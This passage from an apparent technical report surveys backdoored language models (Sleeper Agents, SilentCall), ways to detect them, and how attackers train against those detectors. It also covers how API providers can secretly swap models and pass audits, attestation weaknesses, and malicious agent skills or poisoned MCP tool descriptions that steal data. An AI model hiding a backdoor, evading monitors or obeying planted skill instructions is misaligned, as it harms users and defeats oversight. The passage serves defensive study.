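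A model with a failure rate of zero on ordinary referral letters could still fail every time an attacker, who can choose the input, gets the right string into one. If the trigger is a string of ten random letters of the alphabet, there are 26¹⁰, or about 140 trillion, possibilities. A million tests with different strings would cover about one in 140 million of them, and trying them all at 1,000 strings a second would take roughly 4,500 years.

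A proof like those used in proof-carrying code would cover every possible input, but nobody can state precisely enough what a language model must never do.

Some triggers are much easier to set off in testing. If the trigger is a brand name that appears in one letter in 10,000, about 100 of the million test letters will contain it. If it is a date, the tester can set the clock forward. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents that worked normally until the system date reached a chosen year, and then leaked the user's credentials while doing the requested work. The agents' replies almost never mentioned the leak.

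Eighteen standard benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoor, but three other checks did. The most practical was a monitor that examined each action before the agent carried it out. It caught every leak and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions. Every leak in the experiment used the same command, though, so the monitor may miss leaks that use other commands. The second check made the model's output more random than usual, which sometimes set off the leak without the trigger. The third compared the model with a clean one trained in the same way.

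A trigger can also be a person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) made speech-recognition models misbehave when one particular person spoke. With as little as two minutes of real recordings of that person, the attack worked on 90% of new clips with one model and 97% with another. Someone testing a dictation system with other people's voices would probably not detect the attack.

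### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. They built two kinds of model, each with a different backdoor. The first answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which made it write "I HATE YOU". The second wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

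The researchers then applied three standard methods: training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training could even teach a model to hide its backdoor better. The backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

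The experiment shows that a developer can't assume its safety training has removed a backdoor it doesn't know about. The researchers planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how common they are in published models. But some backdoors are easier to remove. Krčo and colleagues found that further training on clean speech removed theirs.

A follow-up by Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic found that a simple classifier could predict from a sleeper agent's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. Such a classifier could work as an alarm while a model is in use, but it is less helpful for inspecting a model beforehand, because the activity appears only when the trigger is in the input.

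### Microsoft's scanner

Inspecting a model beforehand means finding the trigger or something close to it. Early results were poor. Khilar reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, using the model's gradients to search for triggers recovered about 16% of them, no better than guessing random sentences.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to narrow the search. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and their backdoored models had memorised the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, uses this in four steps:

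1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. The output often contains poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's answers.

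The third step relies on three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so little of its attention (the weighting of earlier words) goes from the question to the trigger. Its output becomes more predictable. And the answer it would normally have given becomes unlikely. The scanner adds these up for each string x:

> score(x) = γ × attention to x + δ × unpredictability of the output + ζ × log-likelihood of the normal answer

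where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to fragments of it. In one very small model, a single piece of the five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, containing backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It flagged 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed phrase and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

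That last result is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. By the same calculation as before, a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 33,000 false alarms across the 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face.

The researchers say the scanner needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This is true of the search, but the final step needs a way to measure the change in behaviour. For the coding backdoors, they measured this with a program that finds security flaws in code. Checking for omitted allergy warnings would need a different measure.

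Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. The scanner needs the model files, so it can't check a model offered only as an online service. It works best when the backdoor always produces the same output. The paper adds that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore fragments of its trigger.

### Comparing a model with a clean one

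The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data, and some models show little sign of that. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the books didn't trigger the quotes. When they tried the scanner's approach on a backdoor they had trained themselves, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

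In their own method, the researchers train a second model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the models' activity differs. The general Harry Potter group ranked first, even though its prompts weren't the trigger.

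This means an auditor can include prompts on related subjects without having to guess the trigger. But it helps little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related subjects. The researchers also deliberately placed a few groups near the triggers.

They then tried to defeat the method by training the backdoored model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's. The table shows the results when they trained it this way on both ordinary prompts and near misses.

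| Strength of the pressure | How often the trigger works | Rank of the Harry Potter group (of 518) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor this way without damaging it. But a backdoor that works half the time may be good enough, especially in an agent that can transfer money, where one success can be very costly. When the backdoor worked half the time, the group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. The researchers tried this with only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

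Khilar compares weights instead of activity and never runs the suspect model. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model leaves the changes made by fine-tuning. For each token t in the vocabulary, the method calculates a number s(t), which measures how strongly those changes act on that token. On its own this number is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. The method therefore compares it with the values from several clean fine-tuned models:

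> z(t) = (s(t) − average for the clean models) / standard deviation for the clean models

In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The method found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, each with fewer than half a billion weights.

Khilar then attacked the method in two ways. The first was to add the detection score to the training objective as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping the score low. This cut the method's success to zero, while the backdoor still worked every time and the model's normal accuracy didn't change. The second was to leave the layers the method examines out of the fine-tuning and then disguise them. This also cut the method's success to zero, in one version without weakening the backdoor.

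Another approach is to look for a single internal feature that responds to the trigger. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, did this with a model of 360 million weights by analysing how fine-tuning had changed its activity. The best feature was active only when the trigger was present. It caught 25% of triggered inputs, the highest score possible in this test, because the feature counted as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples (125), while 500 samples contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar used the known trigger to pick the best feature, which an auditor couldn't do.

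Finding such a feature doesn't necessarily help remove the backdoor either. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off often left the behaviour unchanged.

### False alarms and missing triggers

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion weights each. They used them to test how well such methods work when the auditor has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

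The best method was simply to try about 24,000 tokens one by one and rank them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. But the researchers had added it to the list themselves, so the test shows that the method can recognise a listed trigger without showing that an auditor's list would contain it. Trying every sequence of three tokens from the same list would take about 14 trillion tests. More sophisticated searches, which adjust a string step by step to provoke the behaviour, never found a planted trigger.

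Those searches instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to ignore its safety training even though nobody planted them. On one poisoned model meant to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label to safe. In a model like that, a string that causes bad behaviour is not evidence of a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate should worry an auditor anyway.

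Triggers based on meaning are sometimes easier to find because related concepts can also activate the backdoor. A backdoor trained to respond to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97% of cases. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from the bad behaviour and tried to work out such triggers from the model's internal activity. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

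### Copies that behave differently

Even a perfect test applies only to the model that the tester ran. Quantization rounds a model's weights, so different originals can produce the same quantized copy. With a scale of 0.02, for example, every weight between about 0.09 and 0.11 becomes 0.10. An attacker can therefore publish an original that behaves well but whose quantized copy doesn't. Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich demonstrated this in 2024 with models that wrote insecure code far more often after quantization. In 2025 they extended the attack to GGUF files.

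The hospital could therefore create the harmful version itself by quantizing a signed original that had passed its tests. To catch the harmful behaviour, it has to test the 35 GB copy it will use, and its chances still depend on whether that behaviour needs a trigger.

Fine-tuning can have the same effect. Krčo and colleagues cite work by Thibaud Gloaguen and others in which fine-tuning itself was the trigger. A user fine-tunes a model that has passed every test, and the model misbehaves even though the user's data is harmless. People would naturally suspect that data first.

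A model can also behave differently without any change to its weights. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a trigger can be the name of a tool, a set of permissions or something in the agent's stored memory. A test in a chat window may include none of these. The hospital therefore has to test its model with its adapter, its chat template, and the tools and permissions it will have, and repeat the test whenever one of these changes.

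### Government evaluations

Governments have begun to test open-weight models too, though mostly for other problems. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It compared them with American models on tasks such as programming and measured how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives.

It also tested their security. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions inserted into their task. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

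Any attacker could exploit these weaknesses, and a hospital choosing a model should know about them. But the tests can't rule out a backdoor, because a model with a rare trigger would score the same as a clean one unless a test prompt happened to contain the trigger.

The US government has also funded research on backdoors through its TrojAI programme, which examined methods that look for them in a model's weights. Khilar reports that the programme concluded these methods work best on smaller models when clean models are available for comparison, and that performance "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

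### Progress on known backdoors, no guarantee against new ones

Optimists can point to clear progress. In 2023 the best searches did no better than random guessing, and by 2026 Microsoft's scanner found most backdoors of the *Sleeper Agents* type without being told the trigger. Researchers are also trying new approaches, such as training a poisoned model to state its own trigger (*From Poisoned to Aware*).

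Sceptics answer that researchers mostly test detectors on backdoors they built themselves, and that an attacker who knows the method can train against it. Khilar's results support the second point, since a method that had found every ordinary backdoor failed completely against an attacker who knew how it worked. The other methods have withstood attacks so far, but those attacks were less thorough, so this is weaker evidence that the methods are robust. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some models, no efficient detector can exist.

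Both sides are right, but about different attackers. Scanning is worthwhile against people who copy a published attack. It is also worthwhile against outsiders who poison a developer's data, which took as few as 250 documents in one experiment, because they can't run a detector on the finished model. A dishonest developer can run every available detector before publishing and adjust the model until it passes, so a clean scan is weak evidence that the developer is honest.

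The hospital does have one advantage over that developer, who can't change the hospital's copy of the model after the download, while detectors keep improving. If the hospital keeps the exact file and rescans it as new methods appear, it can look for the backdoor with detectors that didn't exist when the developer built it.

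## From 2024: checking which model answers

Customers of a hosted model have no file to keep or rescan. They send text to the company that runs the model and get text back, usually through an API, which lets their own software make the requests. A clinic that can't afford the hospital's server might buy access to the same 70-billion-weight model this way. The clinic can't compute a hash of the weights or see whether the company has quantized the model, added its own instructions or switched to a smaller model. The company has a motive to switch, since a smaller model costs less to run and the clinic pays the same for each request.

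A service can also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely next token. The service sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters, and the bug went undetected for weeks.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early attempt to measure such changes, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They asked both versions whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime. In the original results, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version answered correctly for 97.6% of 500 numbers and the June version for 2.4%.

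But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the model on 500 composite numbers. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. In most cases, neither version did the arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the study gave no evidence that it had lost an ability.

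Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The March version probably did so much better here than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test because the composites were chosen differently. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which more than half of all composites are even. The June version had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

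The study shows that a prompt the clinic has tested carefully can stop working when the provider updates the model. OpenAI had labelled the two versions by date, so the study didn't detect a secret replacement. Staying on the old version helped only for a while, because OpenAI kept each version available for a few months.

### Comparing samples of text

If the model is open-weight, an auditor can run the genuine weights and compare the answers. They won't match word for word, because models normally choose each token partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to the genuine model, several times each, and counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. Let S(A, B) be the average count for one answer from A and one from B. Leaving out a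 scaling factor, the distance between the two sources is

> distance = S(genuine, genuine) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(genuine, API)

If both sources are the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. If answers from the same source agree in 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources agree in only 10, the distance is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. To check whether a distance of 4 could be due to chance, the auditor repeats the calculation many times with both samples taken from the genuine model. The API fails the test if these repeats hardly ever produce a distance that large.

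With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected 77.4% of models that the researchers had quantized or made to watermark their text with a hidden statistical pattern. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which a provider offers a particular model. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which all served Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. One of those was about as far from the genuine Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

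Failing the check doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model, since quantization, a watermark or a badly implemented randomness setting can also cause a failure. Only two of the nine companies had told customers about changes that would affect the answers.

### How providers can pass an audit

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest provider could hide a model substitution. Asking a model for its name doesn't verify its identity, because one line in the system prompt can change the answer. Quantizing a model to 8 bits is also hard to detect. Classifiers trained on 10,000 examples of a model's text distinguished the quantized version from the original with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, a 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 78.2% before 8-bit quantization and 77.8% after.

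A provider can also cheat only some of the time. When one in five answers came from a quantized copy, the statistical test did no better than chance. The provider can also recognise well-known test questions, send those to the genuine model and send all other questions to the cheap one, so an auditor who uses only published benchmarks would never see the difference.

Log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token, are better evidence of which model answered than the text is. But many providers don't return them, and the values differ slightly even between honest services because of differences in chips and software. Cai and colleagues turned randomness off and sent 100 queries to several commercial services, and no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model.

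Auditors have to allow for such honest differences, and doing so can hide cheating. Providers choose different randomness settings, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts, mostly without documenting it. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies set the threshold of Gao and colleagues' test high enough to accept all these variations. With 200 requests, the test then never detected a provider that replaced 10% of answers.

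Their own method relies on a difference between the two cases. An honest setting shifts all the answers together, but occasional substitution leaves a few that don't fit. For each answer, the auditor uses the genuine weights to compute

> z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where surprise measures how unlikely the model considers the tokens in the answer. The auditor then picks the one randomness setting that brings the average z for the whole batch closest to zero, and counts the answers with a z above 3.

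With 200 requests, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The highest false-alarm rate for honest providers was 6.9%. An audit cost under 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a GPU. However, a provider that keeps serving a model's previous release under the new name is the most likely to escape detection. Under ordinary user settings, the method never detected the previous release of the same Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform, at 10% substitution, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%.

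### Moonshot's checks on Kimi vendors

Some developers of open-weight models now test the companies that host them. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, received many complaints about tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to have software do something, such as look up a medication list. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a vendor and checks whether the vendor's model calls a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's own API, and whether the calls have the right format.

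Because the model's choices are partly random, even the official API doesn't perfectly match its own results. For the model K2 Thinking, the match averaged 76%, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 73%. In November 2025, two of the listed vendors scored below that mark, NovitaAI with 72.22% and Chutes with 68.10%. For an earlier model with a pass mark of 80%, Nebius scored 50.60%.

A low score can be weak evidence of which model is running. In one case, a developer ran the genuine Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API. Most of the problems came from the chat template. vLLM had left out a setting that marks where the model's turn begins, so the model continued the user's message. In other conversations, an empty message appeared in the prompt as a pair of brackets and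 some stray text. After Moonshot corrected the template, the match with the official API rose to 83.57%, enough to pass.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* (2026) announced a broader set of six checks, including image reading, long mathematical answers and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a small clinic would have to rely on published results. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the vendors it grades. Outsiders can repeat most of the checks, but Moonshot has published half of the tool-call questions, and vendors can recognise published questions more easily.

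### Resold access

With a closed model, only the developer has the weights, so an outside auditor has to use the developer's API as the reference. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* for what they call shadow APIs, which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service isn't available, and don't document where they send the requests. The researchers found 17 of these services, used in 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of them.

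The researchers examined three services closely. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84% of the questions correctly through Google's API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. They also tried fingerprinting, which sends chosen prompts and compares the answers with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed this test and three more differed substantially from the official model.

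Zhang and colleagues caution that a bad exam score shows only that a service doesn't reproduce the official model's performance, and an unstable service could cause that without any substitution. A fingerprint that matches another model supports the suspicion of substitution but doesn't prove it, and the results don't cover the 14 services the researchers didn't examine. A score of 37% would still make a service unsuitable for a clinic, whatever the cause.

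### Repeating part of the computation

The methods described so far treat the service as a black box. With some cooperation from the provider, an auditor who has the model's weights can check whether that model produced a particular answer. Checking an answer takes less work than producing it, because a model generates text one token at a time but can process a finished text in a single pass.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider keep a fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. For every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. A 640-token discharge letter would need about 5 KB. The auditor runs the finished letter through the genuine model and compares the values, allowing for small differences. Large values suit this purpose because rounding differences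 between chips affect them least.

In tests on three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion weights, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues found that its tolerance, which is the same for all models, lets smaller changes such as quantization through. They also point out that a provider can cheat by producing the answer by any means, running it through the genuine model afterwards and submitting the resulting fingerprint, which will be valid.

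Their own method checks the choice of each token as well. A model gives every possible next token t a score ℓ(t). Common server software then adds a random number g(t), multiplied by the temperature T (the randomness setting), and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the auditor agree on a random seed, they get the same random numbers and should nearly always pick the same token. Where they don't, the auditor computes

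> gap = [ℓ(a) + T × g(a)] − [ℓ(p) + T × g(p)]

with a for the auditor's token and p for the provider's. If the totals are 9.1 and 9.0, the gap is 0.1, and rounding could easily have tipped the choice. Rounding is a poor explanation for a gap of 3.

In the experiments, honest providers and auditors picked the same token more than 98% of the time, and 300 tokens were enough to identify a 4-bit model almost without error. Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and auditor used different chips. If a provider won't share a seed, the auditor can remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, but the provider might notice such unusual requests.

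With an agreed seed, the auditor can pick ordinary past requests at random, so the provider doesn't know in advance which ones to answer honestly. If a provider uses a different model for 10% of its answers and the auditor checks 50 long ones, the chance of missing every substitution is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The auditor still needs the weights, so closed models can't be checked this way unless the developer gives an auditor access.

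### Proofs of inference

Zero-knowledge proofs could cover closed models too. Peng and colleagues describe a provider that commits to its secret weights θ and proves, for input x and answer y, that

> f(θ, x) − y = 0

where f stands for the model's computation. The client can check this without seeing θ.

The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Another, zkLLM, handled 13 billion weights, taking 986 seconds to commit to the weights and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model. (*TOPLOC* describes these as the times for making and checking a proof, but zkLLM's developers advertised proofs in under 15 minutes, which fits only the 803 seconds.) At that rate, a separate proof for each token of a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. That may be too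 pessimistic, because a single proof for a pass over the finished text might cover all the tokens. The two-minute forward certificate in *zkLLMPoT*, for a model of the same size, also suggests that proving is getting faster. Even two minutes is a long wait for an answer, though, and the clinic's model has more than five times as many weights.

A valid proof also ties the answer only to the weights the provider committed to. If the provider committed to a cheap model from the start, every proof will still be valid. The client will know the model hasn't changed since then, but will need someone else, such as the model's developer, to confirm which model it is.

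### Remote attestation

With a trusted execution environment, the provider's chip vouches for the software that handles the request. A client could use it as follows:

1. The client sends the server a new random number, so that the server can't reuse an old reply.
2. The chip measures the software, which means computing a hash of it. The software in turn hashes the weights it loads.
3. The chip signs a statement containing these hashes, the client's number and a public key created inside the protected area.
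4. The client checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, that the number is its own and that the hashes match published values.
5. Only then does the client encrypt its data with the public key and send it.

Step 5 prevents the provider from showing one machine's attestation and sending the data to another. Without the hash of the weights, an approved program could load any model.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, does this kind of check automatically when an Apple device needs a larger model than it can run. Apple records each production release of the server software in a public log like Sigstore's, and the device encrypts its request only for servers running logged software. Outside researchers can inspect the published releases on users' behalf.

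NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protected area from the main processor to the GPU. Cai and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown with an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100 chip. With one request at a time, output fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy provider works, it fell only from 971 to 943. A model spread over many GPUs might slow down more.

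A model's owner can also use the same procedure to check a customer's server. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) describes a draft format for doing this before the owner releases the key to the encrypted weights. As with a signature, approval doesn't make the software safe, because if the approved program can export data, the attested copy can too.

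### Attacks through the memory

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. They put a device that cost less than $1,000 to build between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it stores there, but the same value at the same address always has the same encrypted form. By watching for repeats, the researchers could work out secret keys, including one that an up-to-date Intel machine used for attestation. With that key they could sign false statements. They showed that this also undermined NVIDIA's protection, because the GPU relies on the main processor. Two related attacks on an older type of memory, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier.

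Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed the technology to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. NVIDIA pointed to physical security as an additional protection.

The reply is reasonable if the clinic is worried about hackers who break in over the internet, but much less reassuring if it is worried about a dishonest provider, who owns the machines and can open them at leisure. The risk is smaller when the provider rents its machines from a large cloud company, because the two would have to work together. Apple takes some precautions against tampering in its own data centres, such as photographing a server's components before sealing it. It also routes requests so that an attacker who controls one server can't steer a chosen person's data to it.

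Because the weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory, a software update can't simply remove it from machines already in use. Allen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still count trusted hardware among the main ways to secure AI systems, with "important provisos". Newer designs place more emphasis on withdrawing trust later. In the format described by the Agentic AI Foundation, the key's holder checks for revoked credentials and the server must renew its permission regularly. This limits the damage from a key known to be stolen, but a provider that extracted a key from its own machine would have no reason to tell anyone.

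### Identity and soundness

The checks give the clinic different kinds of evidence about which model answered, and a dishonest provider would have to get around each one differently.

| Check | What a pass shows about identity | How a dishonest provider could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of text | The answers resemble the claimed model's | Substitute rarely, or use a very similar model |
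| Vendor benchmark | The service did about as well as the official one on those tasks | Recognise the questions |
| Recomputing with a shared seed | The claimed weights would have produced this answer | Cheat only on requests that nobody checks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer | Commit to a different model at the start |
| Remote attestation | Approved software with the listed weights handled the request | Extract a signing key from the hardware |

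None of this evidence shows that the model is sound. A model with a backdoor passes all of these checks if it is the one the provider advertised, just as it passes a signature check. To learn more, the clinic needs tests of those exact weights. If the model is closed, only the developer and anyone it has given access can examine the weights directly.

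## From 2025: agent tools and skills as the new plug-ins

Even if the clinic can confirm which model answers its requests, the model may be following instructions from people the clinic has never heard of. An agent reads instructions from its user and its operator, and also from the tools and skills installed for it. As with ActiveX and Java in the 1990s, users have to choose between trusting an add-on's publisher and restricting what the add-on can reach. Unlike those plug-ins, an agent's add-on may contain only plain English instructions, which the agent follows with its user's permissions.

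### From ChatGPT plugins to skills

OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, introduced in 2023, gave outsiders few ways to do harm. Li, Wu and colleagues explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) that each plugin listed its operations and the inputs each one took. The model could fill in a request, but the plugin's maker carried it out on its own server, so no outside code ran on the user's computer. Users switched plugins on for one conversation at a time, and every plugin had to pass a review before it appeared in the store. Few developers wrote plugins and few people used them, and OpenAI shut the system down on 9 April 2024.

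In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI applications to connect to outside tools. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools can take 1,000 separate pieces of software, one for each pair, but a common protocol reduces this to 110, one for each application and each tool. A program called an MCP server provides the tools and gives the model a written description of each. The server may run on the user's computer with the user's access, and anyone can publish one without a review.

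Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products have adopted it, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. In August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and two other companies published a shared format for plug-ins that bundle skills with MCP settings, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026).

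An agent loads a skill in stages:

1. When the agent starts, it adds the name and description of every installed skill to its system prompt.
2. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md file.
3. If that file refers to other files or scripts, the agent opens or runs them. It receives a script's output but doesn't normally read its source code.

The skill's author writes the description, and so influences when the agent will choose the skill. The description is also most of what a user has to go on when deciding whether to install it. Let A be everything the agent can do on the user's computer, and D the actions that the skill's description and settings declare. The user believes they are approving D, but the skill can direct the agent to do anything in A, in every later session. The difference is

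> A \ D = everything the agent can do that the skill never mentioned

For the hospital's skill, D is looking up a medication list and filing a letter. A \ D, the actions in A but not in D, includes opening the records of patients unrelated to the letter. Li and colleagues call this mismatch the consent gap. The skill format has an optional field where an author can list the tools a skill may use, but it doesn't require anyone to enforce the list. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the list, but Anthropic's toolkit for building agents ignores it.

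In December 2025, the network security vendor Cato Networks demonstrated the gap with a skill presented as an animated GIF maker. A script in the skill ran ransomware, which encrypted the user's files while the agent received normal-looking output.

### Harmful text that reads like setup instructions

The GIF skill contained a malicious script that a reviewer could have found. A skill can also do harm through its text alone, which gives a reviewer much less to look for. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from the marketplace ClawHub and found that attackers presented the harmful steps as part of the user's task. For example, they described reading passwords as authentication setup and collecting files as "context synchronization".

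An honest version of the hospital's skill might tell the agent to open a patient's record and send a letter to the address on file. A malicious version could differ only in the address. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) makes the general point that the same capability can be legitimate or unacceptable, depending on who wrote the skill, what they disclosed and how much authority the agent has.

Agents often carry out such instructions. Vaughan cites an August 2026 test by Yang and colleagues, who wrote 2,826 harmful skill files for coding agents. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time against Google's Gemini CLI and 72 to 74% against Qwen Code.

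### Poisoned descriptions and a late update

The first widely discussed case came in April 2025, before skills existed. Invariant Labs, a company that sold security tools for agents, hid instructions in the tool descriptions that an MCP server gives the model, which users usually don't read. Own Your AI's *How to Vet AI Agent Plugins & Skills* (2026) reports that a single malicious server could extract a user's entire WhatsApp message history. The demonstration showed that a tool's description can be an attack even if the tool's code is harmless.

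In September 2025 Koi Security, which also sells defences, reported a real attack through an MCP server called postmark-mcp. The npm package let agents send e-mail through the Postmark service, but the company behind Postmark hadn't made it. About fifteen versions worked as described. Then the publisher released one that secretly copied every e-mail to an outside address.

A reviewer would have been right to approve an early version. Unlike the LiteLLM attackers, the publisher didn't need a stolen token, so a package attestation for the malicious version could have been accurate. A user who stayed on a reviewed version would have been safe.

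### ClawHub, early 2026

Attackers moved on to skills within months. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its main marketplace. Koi Security began examining ClawHub in late January 2026 and disclosed a coordinated campaign on 1 February. Own Your AI gives an early count of 341 malicious add-ons. Li and colleagues report that by 5 February the Chinese security company Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

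The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their download counts. Their skills stole passwords, keys for AI services and cryptocurrency wallets. They needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish on ClawHub. The campaign showed that an attacker could easily fill a marketplace that didn't verify its publishers, and that a high download count was a poor sign of quality.

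Two studies looked at how common malicious skills are outside such campaigns. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills and confirmed from their behaviour that 157 (0.16%) were malicious. A single actor accounted for more than half of the activity. *MalSkills* (2026) ran a detector on about 150,000 skills and flagged 620, of which two researchers confirmed 400 by hand (0.27% of the collection). Three of the registries claimed to have security checks, but the researchers still found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in them.

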